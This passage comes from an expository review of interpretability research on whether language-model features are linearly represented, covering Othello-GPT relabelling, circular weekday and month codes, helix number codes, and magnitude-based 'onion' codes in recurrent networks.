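Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, deal with the same problem from the side of the label. They complain that the weak form of the hypothesis, that *some* features are directions, can survive any counterexample through "post hoc redefinition of features". Their remedy is to make claims about one feature at a time. Before testing, the researcher has to fix the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset. Fixing the feature includes saying how to label each input, how to score errors and how much error ε to tolerate. The feature is then linearly represented if some weights *W* and offset *b* satisfy

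average error of *Wx* + *b* on the dataset ≤ ε

This claim is about whether the feature can be read. The survey separates it from the claim that the model uses the representation, which must be tested with an intervention. The model uses the representation if a specified change to the activation changes the output as a real change in the feature would.

The Othello results show why all these details matter. Colour is linearly represented on a dataset of only black's turns but not on a dataset of all turns, even though the model, layer and feature are the same. With a tolerance of 30%, the original linear probes for black, white and empty pass after all, mostly because of the empty squares. In the last layers of the model that Hazineh and colleagues trained, ownership passes the test for reading but fails the test for use.

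The definition makes claims testable but not necessarily interesting, because it accepts any labelling rule, including "the activation falls on the positive side of this randomly chosen plane". That feature is linearly represented without error in every network, so a fair rescue has to meet further conditions.

### What a fair rescue has to show

The researcher should state the new variable in advance and define it without referring to the activations. In the Othello case, only the second study met both conditions. Nanda arrived at disc ownership by examining neurons after linear probes for colour had failed, so his first result was partly exploratory. But ownership can be worked out from the moves alone, and Hazineh and colleagues, who knew of his result, found the same code in their own model.

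The new variable should also be simple. Ownership meets this test because it is colour times turn, with no adjustable numbers. The test rules out variables defined by long lists of exceptions, but it doesn't help when both descriptions are short. Colour is also ownership times turn, so someone who had started with ownership would think colour was the contrived variable.

For a redefinition to be fair, later layers should read the new variable, because how the network uses it can decide between definitions that otherwise fit equally well. In Othello-GPT, some neurons respond to combinations of "mine" and "theirs", whether the pieces are black or white. Hazineh and colleagues found that their model seemed to develop and use its representation of the board about halfway through its layers.

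A linear variable also makes it easier to find out where the information comes from. A transformer's running activation is the sum of what earlier components have written, so a weighted sum of its entries splits into one contribution from each component. Nanda and colleagues used this to examine how the model computes which squares are empty. They calculated from the weights what the first layer's attention heads write when someone plays on a square. This output pointed nearly opposite to the probe's "empty" direction, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86. The agreement is hard to attribute to the probe alone, because the heads' output was calculated from the model's own weights.

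Adding a single fixed vector should be enough to change the variable. This restriction matters because an unrestricted map can use a different edit for every case, while a fixed vector makes the same edit each time. Ownership passes this test, as the edits to Othello-GPT showed. A researcher may have the right variable and still fail the test if the feature's values lie on a curve, because no single vector then moves the model from each value to the next.

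Finally, the result should hold on new data, and the names in the Pythia experiment show that new examples of the same kind are not enough. Nanda's probes worked on 1,000 unseen games, but these were random games like the ones in training. Chawla and colleagues ran a harder test and found that they could also use their vectors for ordinary Othello to edit the board in games with different rules.

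A method should also fail when there is no feature to find. Nanda's linear probe reached at most 37% accuracy on a randomly initialised model. But about half the squares are empty on average over a full game, so answering "empty" every time would score higher. The low accuracy may therefore only show that the probe was badly fitted.

### A relabelling that fails

Suppose that a researcher has a failed linear probe for colour and wants to save the claim that it found a linear feature. For each position in the dataset, the researcher notes whether the probe was right about a certain disc. Let *e* be +1 if it was and −1 if it was not. The researcher then defines a new label, "quasi-black", as

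*q* = *c*·*e*

where *c* is the disc's colour, +1 for black and −1 for white. A quasi-black disc is a black disc that the probe called black or a white disc that the probe called black. The probe now has perfect accuracy.

This has the same form as the good relabelling, *m* = *c*·*t*. But anyone can work out *t*, whose turn it is, by following the game, while *e* depends on the probe's mistakes, so the researcher could not have stated it in advance. *e* is also not simple, because a probe that does no better than chance on occupied squares needs an exception for about half of them.

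Quasi-blackness has no bearing on which moves are legal in Othello, so later layers don't need to read it. Adding the probe's vector would change the probe's output, but there is no reason to expect the model to play as if the disc had changed sides.

On new games, the researcher can keep the old list of exceptions and treat every new disc as having its ordinary colour, but then the probe's accuracy falls back to chance. Alternatively, the researcher can run the probe on the new games and update the list to match its output. The probe is then always right, but it would be just as accurate on an untrained network.

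A list of exceptions can still help the researcher find a rule. If the probe made mistakes exactly on white's turns, *e* would equal *t*, and the researcher could replace the list with a rule about whose turn it is. Quasi-black would then mean "mine", a variable worth testing on new games.

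## Do circular features break linearity or only one-dimensionality?

Relabelling was enough to make the Othello board linear, but the days of the week are harder to handle this way. Some language models place the seven days around a circle in calendar order, and no relabelling turns a circle into a straight line. A circle does fit in a plane, so circular features count mostly against the idea that every feature is one-dimensional, and only a little against addition and scaling.

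Much of the evidence comes from a paper first released as *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Liao and colleagues, 2024) and later retitled *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*.

### When a feature needs two dimensions

Any two unrelated features form a two-dimensional cloud of points if someone plots them together. To exclude such accidental pairs, Engels and colleagues define a *reducible* feature as one whose coordinates split into two groups, *a* and *b*, after some rotation and shift of the space. The split can take either of two forms:

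- The feature is *separable* if *a* and *b* are statistically independent, so that *p*(*a*, *b*) = *p*(*a*)*p*(*b*). Their example is the latitude and longitude of place names. The two numbers occur together, but if knowing one tells you nothing about the other, they are better described as two features.
- The feature is a *mixture* if it combines two features that are never active together, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions than the whole. Their example is the language of a token, in a model with a separate direction for each language. A token may be French or German but not both, so French can count as a one-dimensional feature of its own.

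A feature is *irreducible* if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture. A continuous circle is irreducible. If points are spread evenly around *x*² + *y*² = 1, the feature is not separable, because knowing *x* leaves only two possible values for *y*, however the axes are rotated. It is also not a mixture, because a straight line crosses the circle at no more than two points, so no line contains enough of the data to count as a separate feature.

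Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues replace the yes-or-no definition with two scores. The *separability index* is the least information that *a* gives about *b* across all rotations. The *mixture index* is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. They concede that the degree of reducibility may be subjective, and that both scores describe only the statistics of the activations, not the effects of changing them.

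They also rewrite the sum formula for superposition. Each feature now contributes a short list of numbers *f*ᵢ, and a matrix *V*ᵢ places that list in activation space:

*x* = *V*₁*f*₁ + *V*₂*f*₂ + …

A layer can still hold exponentially many nearly perpendicular features of this kind. But the exponent in the number their proof guarantees shrinks with the square of the features' dimension, so moving from one dimension to two divides it by four. They therefore expect models to use extra dimensions only for features that need them.

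### Finding circles with sparse autoencoders

Each entry in an SAE's dictionary is a single direction, so no single entry can represent a circle. Engels and colleagues trained small SAEs on artificial points around a circle. An SAE with two entries had to use both for every point. An SAE with ten entries spread them around the circle, so that neighbouring entries pointed in similar directions. This suggested that grouping similar entries could recover a circle.

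They applied the idea to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and to Mistral 7B, a larger open model. They grouped the entries by the similarity of their directions, then reconstructed the models' activations from one group at a time, leaving out inputs on which no entry in the group was active. They plotted each reconstruction along its principal components, the directions in which the points vary most. For GPT-2, they sorted about 25,000 entries into 1,000 groups and inspected roughly 500 of the groups by eye. For Mistral, they inspected about 2,000 of 2,700 groups.

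GPT-2 had circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, all in the right order. Among all the GPT-2 groups scored on the two indices, these three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. Mistral had circles for days and months, with tokens for "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and tokens for "winter" between December and January. The SAEs received no information about the calendar, so the circles are hard to dismiss as the product of a probe trained to find them.

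### Testing the circles with calendar sums

A model could represent the weekdays in a circle without ever using that circle. Engels and colleagues therefore chose a task that might depend on it, completing prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Combining seven days with seven durations gives 49 weekday prompts, and there are 144 month prompts.

| Model | Weekday sums correct (of 49) | Month sums correct (of 144) |
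|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from random guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 does no better than guessing, even though it has both circles. The two larger models solve many of the sums but fail when the same problems are written as plain modular arithmetic, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

To find out whether the larger models use their circles, the researchers edited the activation at the token naming the day:

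1. They reduced the activations to five principal components and fitted a linear probe that maps them to a point on a circle. If Monday is day 0 and Sunday is day 6, the target for day α is (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)).
2. They overwrote the point on the circle with the coordinates of another day. They calculated these from the day's number and copied nothing from a prompt that contained it.
3. They replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts, so that no other trace of the original day could interfere.

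They measured the effect by comparing the model's logits, the scores it gives to possible next tokens, for the original answer and the answer for the new day. In the early layers, editing the circle's two coordinates had almost as much effect as replacing the whole activation, which is 4,096 numbers in Mistral, with one from a prompt about the new day. The effect faded from about layer 15, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt.

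The circle edit also usually beat a swap of all five principal components, but this comparison is weaker evidence because the swap left the rest of the activation in place, including any other information about the original day. Because of step 3, the main result shows only that the circle is enough to determine which day the model uses, not that the model normally relies on the circle alone.

The circle from the SAE search worked nearly as well as one fitted to the task. At layer 8 of Mistral, the fitted probe changed the logit difference to −2.58 and the SAE's plane changed it to −2.01, where more negative values favor the new answer more strongly. When the researchers used the layer 8 probes to edit layer 6, the fitted probe had no useful effect (0.03), while the SAE's plane still reached −2.32. The plane found by the unsupervised search therefore seems less specific to one layer.

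Engels and colleagues then tested points off the circle. In layer 5 of Mistral, they tried 100 angles and distances from the center ranging from zero to twice the circle's radius, and recorded which day the model answered. They concluded that the model uses the angle to represent the day.

### Is anything stored between Tuesday and Wednesday?

By the strict definition of irreducibility, a clean circle of the seven days of the week is reducible in the same way as the language of a token. A line through any two of the points contains two days that never occur together with the other five, which makes the feature a mixture. The feature is still a mixture if each day's points vary in distance from the centre, because each day then forms its own ray.

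The softer scores give a borderline result. If the days are equally common, a line through two of them captures two sevenths of the data, or 29%. Engels and colleagues, in their tests on artificial data, treat 36% as a sign of a mixture and 18% as a sign that there is none. Points that filled the gaps between days would lower the score. Engels and colleagues do not require a feature to be continuous, but say continuity would make them more confident that the circle represents time. Olah proposed a similar test in his Anthropic note: if a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, he would count that as some evidence for one multidimensional feature rather than a collection of one-dimensional ones.

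Engels and colleagues tried this with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In layer 30 of Mistral, the activations for early phrases shifted towards the previous day and those for late phrases towards the next. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results. But the researchers only plotted these activations and did not test whether the model used the positions between days.

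*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) ran a harder version of the test on Llama-3.1-8B, using sentences that combined each day with 22 clock times. The activations again moved in the expected direction, but by no more than 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted them about as far. The model did represent the time of day, but 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the weekday plane.

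An intervention confirmed this. For prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", Gupta and colleagues moved the activation round the circle, up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. The prediction changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large push along the part of the early-to-late direction that lies outside the circle moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

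Gupta and colleagues also considered whether the gaps between the days might represent uncertainty about which day is meant, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." Activations for such sentences stayed close to the line from the centre to one of the two days. They conclude that the weekdays are seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. As further evidence, they found that small changes to activations in an early layer had the least effect on later layers when the activations were near one of the seven days. They are cautious about this result because researchers do not fully understand what causes such insensitive regions, and because the days' separate tokens explain part of the pattern.

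The Mistral points for "weekend" suggest that the gaps are not completely empty, but time of day does not seem to fill them. Weekdays are therefore a weaker example of an irreducible feature than they first appeared. Their order still needs explaining, since seven unrelated directions would not by themselves put Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Prieto and others showing that correlations in training text can produce such arrangements. They also point out that weekdays may be unusually discrete, and that other concepts, such as colours, could behave differently.

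### Do the circles add and scale?

If addition holds, the rest of a text should shift all seven days by the same vector without changing the circle's shape. Gupta and colleagues tested this with 32,799 short web page excerpts, each ending in the name of a day. At first, the result seemed to count against the circle, because activations for the same day were spread over a distance of 0.65 times the circle's radius, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days.

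They then made seven versions of each excerpt, changing only the day at the end, and subtracted the average of the seven. The spread fell to 0.23, and the points formed seven clear clusters. A shift shared by all the days accounted for about seven eighths of the original variance. Different contexts mostly moved the whole circle without rotating it, though they also changed its size somewhat.

This is good evidence for addition, but much of the context's effect falls inside the weekday plane, so a probe that uses only a point's position there will confuse the context with the day. Olah says in his note that a multidimensional feature can be added to others if it is nearly perpendicular to them, though he doesn't treat this as strictly necessary. Addition seems to work reasonably well for the weekday circle without it.

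The sweep in Mistral suggests that the angle carries the meaning. Engels and colleagues noticed that the main principal component of their GPT-2 groups was a kind of intensity, which appeared in the plots as the circle's radius. They suggest thinking of the whole structure as a cone.

Gupta and colleagues' results on sentences about uncertain plans suggest that the radius may represent how certain the sentence is about the day. As a sentence became less definite, the activation moved inwards along one day's line without getting closer in angle to the other day. When the two days were equally likely, the average radius was 21 to 27% smaller than when the sentence named a day with certainty. When the sentence favoured the other day, most activations lay along that day's line and moved outwards as confidence increased.

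The radius therefore behaves like confidence, as scaling would suggest, but the model does not represent a choice between two days by adding them. Half of Monday's vector plus half of Tuesday's would give a point midway between them in angle, and the activations do not fall there. This does not violate Olah's condition, which is about adding different features. But we cannot predict how the model handles two values of the same feature from how it combines a day with its context.

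### Numbers on a helix

Numbers are a better test of continuity and use, because there are more of them and models do arithmetic with them constantly. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined three models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the activation for a number *a* is approximately

*x* = *C* · *B*(*a*)

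where *C* is a fixed matrix and *B*(*a*) is a list of nine values. One is the number *a* itself. The other eight are cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for the periods *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each period gives a circle, and the line stretches the circles into a shape that Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalized helix. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a position, so that circle records the last digit. The one with period 2 records whether a number is odd or even.

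Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use this shape by running a sum with the wrong first number and replacing that number's activation with the helix's prediction for the right one. They measured how much the logit for the right answer rose. The table gives the largest effect in any layer of GPT-J, along with the effects of the real activation, its first nine principal components and a nine-term polynomial.

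| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| *a* mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the whole activation and does better than the principal components. The circles alone, without the line, reach 6.83, so they account for most of the helix's effect. The polynomial, which has as many terms but no repeating parts, recovers only 37%. On three of the other tasks, the helix does worse than the principal components, so it probably leaves out some of what the model stores about numbers.

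The fit is not just a result of having nine adjustable terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no causal effect, and numbers left out of the original fit still had suitable positions on the helix. A point on the helix can therefore be predicted from its neighbours, whereas the gaps between weekdays did not predict time of day.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use circles because a straight line is too imprecise. In preliminary tests, GPT-J's linear representation of numbers was noisy enough that adding with it would have been considerably less accurate. They compare the circles to decimal digits and the line to a slide rule.

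They propose that the models add by rotation, as one might add hours on a clock face. This would require combining the coordinates of the two numbers by a rule such as

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

In GPT-J, the middle layers appear to build a helix for the sum and the later layers turn it into an answer. But the researchers could not find the multiplication in the network, so the exact method remained a conjecture.

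*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports similar wave-like codes in six models from three families when the models read ordinary text rather than sums. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that models trained on addition from scratch do not always develop these codes, and that whether they do depends on how the tokenizer splits numbers.

### Llama turns August into 8

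A model that represents months on a circle and adds by rotation should find the month six months after August by going halfway round the circle. Engels and colleagues found some evidence for such a method. After removing everything they could attribute separately to the starting day and the duration, they found a clear circle for the answer in layer 25 of Mistral, and suggested the model might be using a clock-like method.

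Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B instead treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February.

They located the addition by finding small subspaces whose contents they could swap between prompts. Just before the main computing step of layer 18, replacing the starting month or the duration gave the expected new answer over 95% of the time. Just after that step, replacing the starting month mostly stopped working, but they could now swap the answer itself. Yet they could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that position until layers 22 to 25. The month circle was present throughout at the word "August", but not where the model did the addition.

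Feucht and colleagues found clearer evidence by moving activations between tasks. When they put the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they put the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. Month questions with sums of 9 and 21 produced different numbers, although the answer to both is September. On a circle of twelve months, 9 and 21 would be the same point, so the model cannot have been relying on that circle to store the sum.

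The method also explains some of Llama's mistakes. Llama often gets "twenty months after October" wrong. For month questions it had answered incorrectly, the same transplant still produced the correct sum 63% of the time. In those cases, Llama had added correctly but failed to convert the sum back into a month.

These results are compatible with the earlier interventions on weekday circles. Engels and colleagues changed the day at its own token, before the model had started the sum. Their edits showed that the circle can determine the starting day, but this does not require the model to rotate anything. They also used Mistral and an earlier version of Llama. Feucht and colleagues do not assume that their mechanism exists in other models, and they did not study subtraction, such as "four months before July".

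The model still computes the sum with circles, but their periods are the ones it uses for ordinary numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10, instead of 7 or 12. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these circles on plain addition, then used the probes to change the model's answers to questions about days, months and hours. This worked only after they made the circles ten times their natural size. For this reason, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by Goodfire, the company where many of the researchers work, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete".

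### What "nonlinear" means for a circle

Much of the disagreement about circles comes from using one word for several properties. Olah distinguished dimension from linearity partly in response to the first version of the paper by Engels and colleagues. The paper's later title is consistent with this distinction, as is their conference poster, which gives their hypothesis as "representations are fundamentally multi-dimensional". Engels and colleagues accept that a linear subspace contains each circle, and leave open whether models use any representation in a way that requires it to be nonlinear.

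Others kept the older usage. Kantamneni and Tegmark say their helix fits Olah's definition of a "nonlinear feature manifold", although under his note it would count as linear if it adds and scales. *Convergent Evolution* states flatly that number representations are not linearly encoded.

Both descriptions of a circle can be correct because they refer to different variables. If the days are numbered from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday and spaced evenly around a circle, a linear probe on the circle's two coordinates can account for at most 66% of the variation in the day's number, because the number drops from 6 to 0 between Sunday and Monday. So the activation is not a linear function of the day's number.

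The same two coordinates are enough for a linear classifier to identify every day without error. If the current day is at angle θ, the score for a day at angle φ is

cos φ · cos θ + sin φ · sin θ = cos(θ − φ)

which is highest for the correct day. A weighted sum can also detect the weekend, since Saturday and Sunday are next to each other. It cannot use this plane to separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days, because a straight line can only cut a circle into two unbroken arcs.

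Replacing the day's number with a cosine and a sine is a redefinition, but a fairly good one by the standards applied to Othello. It is short, it depends only on the calendar, and changing the two values changes the model's answers. However, it fails the test that a single fixed vector should move any day to the next, because the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday.

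The helix allows the same choice. It is a nonlinear function of one number, *a*, but *C* · *B*(*a*) also has exactly the form of a sum of linear features, with nine values and nine directions. Under that description, we could keep every feature one-dimensional by counting each sine and cosine as a separate feature.

The neurons in Llama suggest that this would divide the representation too finely. Feucht and colleagues found that 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18, do most of that layer's addition. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, and keeping only them left it at 86%. The neurons fall into one group per period, and each group writes to the plane of its own circle. Neurons within a group write in different directions in that plane, and the sum of their outputs points to the answer.

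For a period of 5 or 10, neither coordinate has a special role, so the natural unit seems to be the whole circle. But for a period of 2, the sine is zero at every whole number, so the circle collapses to a line. The model has one neuron for odd sums and one for even sums, and they push in opposite directions along that line.

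## Do features stored by magnitude defeat every linear reading?

Csordás and colleagues found that their small recurrent networks store a list of tokens in shared directions, and only the size of each token's contribution marks its place in the list. Because the tokens share directions, a researcher can't replace one and leave the rest of the activation alone, as they can with a weekday once they know which plane holds the circle of weekdays.

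A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps everything it remembers in one vector of fixed length, the hidden state. The networks in this study were gated recurrent units (GRUs). At each step, a GRU computes a candidate state from the old state and the new token. It also computes a gate *z*, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each entry of the state:

new state = (1 − *z*) × old state + *z* × candidate

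A gate near 1 overwrites an entry with new information, and a gate near 0 preserves what was there.

Csordás and colleagues trained networks with 48 to 1,024 hidden units on a million lists, each containing between one and nine random tokens from a set of 30 symbols. Each network read a list followed by a marker, then had to repeat the list, receiving its own previous output as its next input. When a network reaches the marker, its state has to contain every token and each token's position. The 48-unit networks repeated 95% of new lists perfectly, the 64-unit networks 97%, and the larger ones nearly all of them.

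### Three hypotheses about the stored list

A linear code could give each position its own subspace. To look for such a code, the researchers learned a rotation of the state and an assignment of the rotated dimensions to positions. They then copied the dimensions for some positions from one run into another. If the input was *b d a* in the first run and *c f e* in the second, copying the second position from the second run into the first should make the network repeat *b f a*. This worked in the largest networks and failed completely in the smallest.

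They next looked for a subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens. A network with these subspaces could repeat a list by looking up the pair that begins with the token it has just produced. Pair subspaces explained the middle-sized networks, but not those with 48 or 64 units.

The gates suggested a third possibility. In a 1,024-unit network, the gates for different entries shut abruptly at different positions, so each group of entries keeps the token that arrived before its gates shut. In a 64-unit network, all the gates close gradually and together, so each new token enters the state at a smaller scale than the one before. The state would then be roughly

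*h* = *s*₁·*E*[token₁] + *s*₂·*E*[token₂] + …

where *E*[token] is a vector that depends on the token but not on its position, and the scale *s*ⱼ shrinks as the position *j* increases. To test this, the researchers replaced a token by adding *s*ⱼ·(*E*[new] − *E*[old]) to the state. They learned the token vectors and a formula for the scale, *s*ⱼ = *g*γʲ + β*j* + *b*, with separate values of *g*, γ, β and *b* for each entry of the state.

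The table shows how often each kind of edit produced the intended list, averaged over five networks of each size.

| Hidden units | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Magnitude per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The magnitude edit works on networks of every size, including the largest, which have a separate subspace for each position. Its success alone therefore cannot show which code a network uses. Csordás and colleagues suspect that the edit can imitate abruptly closing gates by using a different rate of decay for each entry. The evidence for a magnitude code in the small networks also depends on the failure of the subspace edits there.

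Two controls strengthen that evidence. When the researchers fixed γ and β at 1, so that the magnitude edit could not learn a decaying scale, its accuracy fell to 21%. They also trained 64-unit networks that received no feedback while repeating the list. On those, the pair edit reached 95% and the magnitude edit only 41%, so the subspace search can succeed in a network this small, and the magnitude edit can fail. The magnitude edit has about 2,200 adjustable numbers at this size, which makes it much more constrained than the unrestricted maps that Sutter and colleagues showed could fit any algorithm.

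### A list inside a single number

A single number can hold a list in much the same way. Take the digits 3, 5 and 2, stored as

0.352 = 3 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.001

A linear function of a number *x* has the form α*x* + β, and no values of α and β make it return the middle digit of every *x*. It would have to return 5 for both 0.250 and 0.350, which is possible only if α is zero. But then it would also return 5 for 0.340, whose middle digit is 4. If all digits are equally common, the best linear function accounts for about 1% of the variation in the middle digit, compared with 99% for the first digit.

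Reading one digit at a time works:

1. Multiply 0.352 by 10 and drop the fraction. This gives 3.
2. Subtract 0.3, which leaves 0.052. Multiply by 100 and drop the fraction. This gives 5.
3. Subtract 0.05, which leaves 0.002. Multiply by 1,000. This gives 2.

The small GRUs seem to do something similar with vectors. The output layer scores each of the 30 symbols with a weighted sum of the state and picks the symbol with the highest score, which is the token stored at the largest scale. That token becomes the next input, and the network uses it to remove the token's contribution from the state, which leaves the next token in the list as the largest. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion.

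They also built a toy model that follows this recipe exactly, with scales of 1, 0.4, 0.16 and so on. Any ratio γ between consecutive scales that is below one half keeps the current token dominant, because the later scales add up to at most γ/(1 − γ) times the current one, and that factor is less than 1. All five versions they trained repeated every test list correctly.

Each reading is therefore linear until the network picks the highest score. A linear probe that has to return the whole list at once fails because it cannot make that choice and subtract the result before reading the next token. The researchers trained several probes on the final states of the 64-unit networks:

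| Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear | 1% |
| Nonlinear | 4% |
| New GRU without feedback | 25% |
| New GRU with feedback | 98% |
| Probe that finds a token, subtracts it and repeats | 97% |

These scores appear to count whole lists, so a probe that could read only the first token would still score close to zero. The nonlinear probe failed here, whereas in Othello a nonlinear probe recovered the colours almost perfectly. Someone who relied on the usual linear and nonlinear probes would conclude that the small GRUs had forgotten the list.

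A deep enough network could decode an onion code without feedback by carrying out the nine subtractions in its own layers, so Csordás and colleagues' conclusion that this is impossible is too strong as a general claim. But ordinary probes are not built to carry out these subtractions.

### Addition without scaling

Each combination of a symbol and a position, such as "*b* in second place", can count as a feature that is either present or absent, which gives 30 × 9 = 270 features. In the idealised code, the state is exactly the sum of the vectors for the features present. Composition as addition therefore holds, as does linear representation as Garg and colleagues define it, but linear accessibility fails, except perhaps for the token in first place.

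The toy model also violates the assumption that a longer vector means a more intense feature. The vector for "*b* in third place" is 0.4 times the vector for "*b* in second place", so making it two and a half times longer moves *b* up one place instead of strengthening the same feature. Under the account in Olah's note for Anthropic, a change of meaning must be a change of angle, but here it is a change of length. Any subspace that contains one of these vectors also contains the other, so no subspace isolates a position.

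We can still try to find a better variable, as Nanda did for Othello. The best candidate is a weighted count for each symbol, which adds up the scales of each place the symbol occurs. For the list *b a b*, the count is 1 + 0.16 = 1.16 for *b* and 0.4 for *a*. The state is a sum of 30 vectors, each multiplied by its symbol's count. Thirty directions fit into 64 dimensions without overlapping, so in the idealised code a linear probe could read every count. None of the probes in the study targeted these counts.

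This variable passes several of the tests for a fair relabelling. It has a short definition that doesn't refer to the activations, and the output layer would in effect compare the counts to find the largest. But it doesn't solve the problem as disc ownership did. Othello-GPT doesn't need colour, whereas repeating a list requires the token at each position. To recover those tokens from the 30 counts, someone still has to find the largest count, subtract its scale and start again. The relabelling therefore only moves the nonlinear step from the probe to the interpretation of its output.

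An onion code is easier to edit than to read. The successful edit adds a vector that depends only on the position, the old token and the new token. But the researcher has to know the old token, whereas with a separate subspace for each position they could overwrite it without knowing it. A fixed addition can also affect other positions if the old token is not the expected one. Similarly, adding 0.03 to 0.352 gives 0.382, which changes only the middle digit, but adding it to 0.382 gives 0.412, which changes the first digit as well.

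### From an onion to a spiral

The lists in these experiments were random, unlike natural language. Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) examined a 128-unit LSTM in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*. Other researchers had trained it to repeat the 30,000 most common English words, one speech sound at a time. An LSTM is related to a GRU but has two state vectors instead of one.

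Subtracting the state before each sound from the state after it isolated that sound's contribution. The contributions shrank over the course of a word, as an onion code requires, but their directions also changed. The same sound's contributions had similar directions at neighbouring positions and were nearly perpendicular at distant ones.

Momeni and colleagues therefore tried an edit that shrinks a sound's vector and rotates it by an angle proportional to the sound's position. They call this code a spiral. In edits that turned a real word into a made-up one, the spiral edit worked 72% of the time, the onion edit 63%, and swapping subspaces at most 17%. The spiral's advantage depends partly on the formula for the scale. Adding rotation to a purely decaying scale raised accuracy from 64% to 72%, but adding it to the original onion formula lowered accuracy from 65% to 62%.

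A spiral is a milder exception than a pure onion. If the direction keeps turning, distant positions are almost perpendicular, which is close to having separate subspaces. Momeni and colleagues suggest testing whether the rotation between successive positions approaches a right angle in larger networks. If it does, onion codes and linear codes would be two ends of a continuum, with larger networks closer to the linear end. So far the evidence for spirals comes from a single trained network.

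They also found that responses in the human auditory cortex change less and less from one sound to the next within a word. This pattern fits either code. The recordings do not show whether the brain uses the size of these changes to track position, and there were too few repeated sounds to test for rotation.

### Could a large model use an onion code?

Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one task and one kind of network, and that only the small networks needed an onion code to explain them. Such a code suits reading a list in order or in reverse, but not looking up an arbitrary item. They argue that large models might still use something similar, because language models have to fit an enormous number of features into a comparatively small space. To store thirty symbols in nine positions, a linear code would need 270 distinguishable directions, but an onion code would need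 only 30.

A control experiment in the same paper weakens this argument. The 64-unit networks trained without feedback also repeated the lists perfectly, and a linear probe could recover 89% of the lists from their states. Networks of that size therefore used an onion code when feedback made it workable, not because they lacked space. Space mattered more at 48 units, where the networks without feedback struggled with the task.

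A language model does get feedback while it writes, since each token it produces becomes part of its next input. But a transformer can also access earlier tokens through attention, so it has less need to pack a list into one vector. Interference from other features may also work against an onion code. In the toy model, the ninth token has a scale of about 0.0007, so a little interference would obscure it. Csordás and colleagues found that 16-bit numbers were precise enough for their networks, perhaps because many entries carry redundant copies, but they don't know how much such a code can hold.

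A network without enough room for all its features can also drop some of them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews experiments on recurrent networks with two hidden units that had to recall features after a delay. The networks kept five features with no delay, but only one when the delay was three steps or more.

Nobody appears to have tested directly for onion codes in a transformer. A survey by Lee and colleagues lists them only for GRUs.

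*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, linear probes for various concepts work almost as well after rescaling every activation to the same length. Probes that receive only the length do little better than chance, so these models do not store the tested concepts in overall length. These results do not rule out an onion code, because it depends on the relative sizes of the contributions within an activation, and rescaling multiplies them all by the same factor.

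For the same reason, layer normalisation would not destroy an onion code. In this step, a transformer rescales an activation to a standard size before a component reads it. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, notes that a related method, RMSNorm, scales a feature and the interference around it by the same factor, so the ratios 1 : 0.4 : 0.16 would stay the same.

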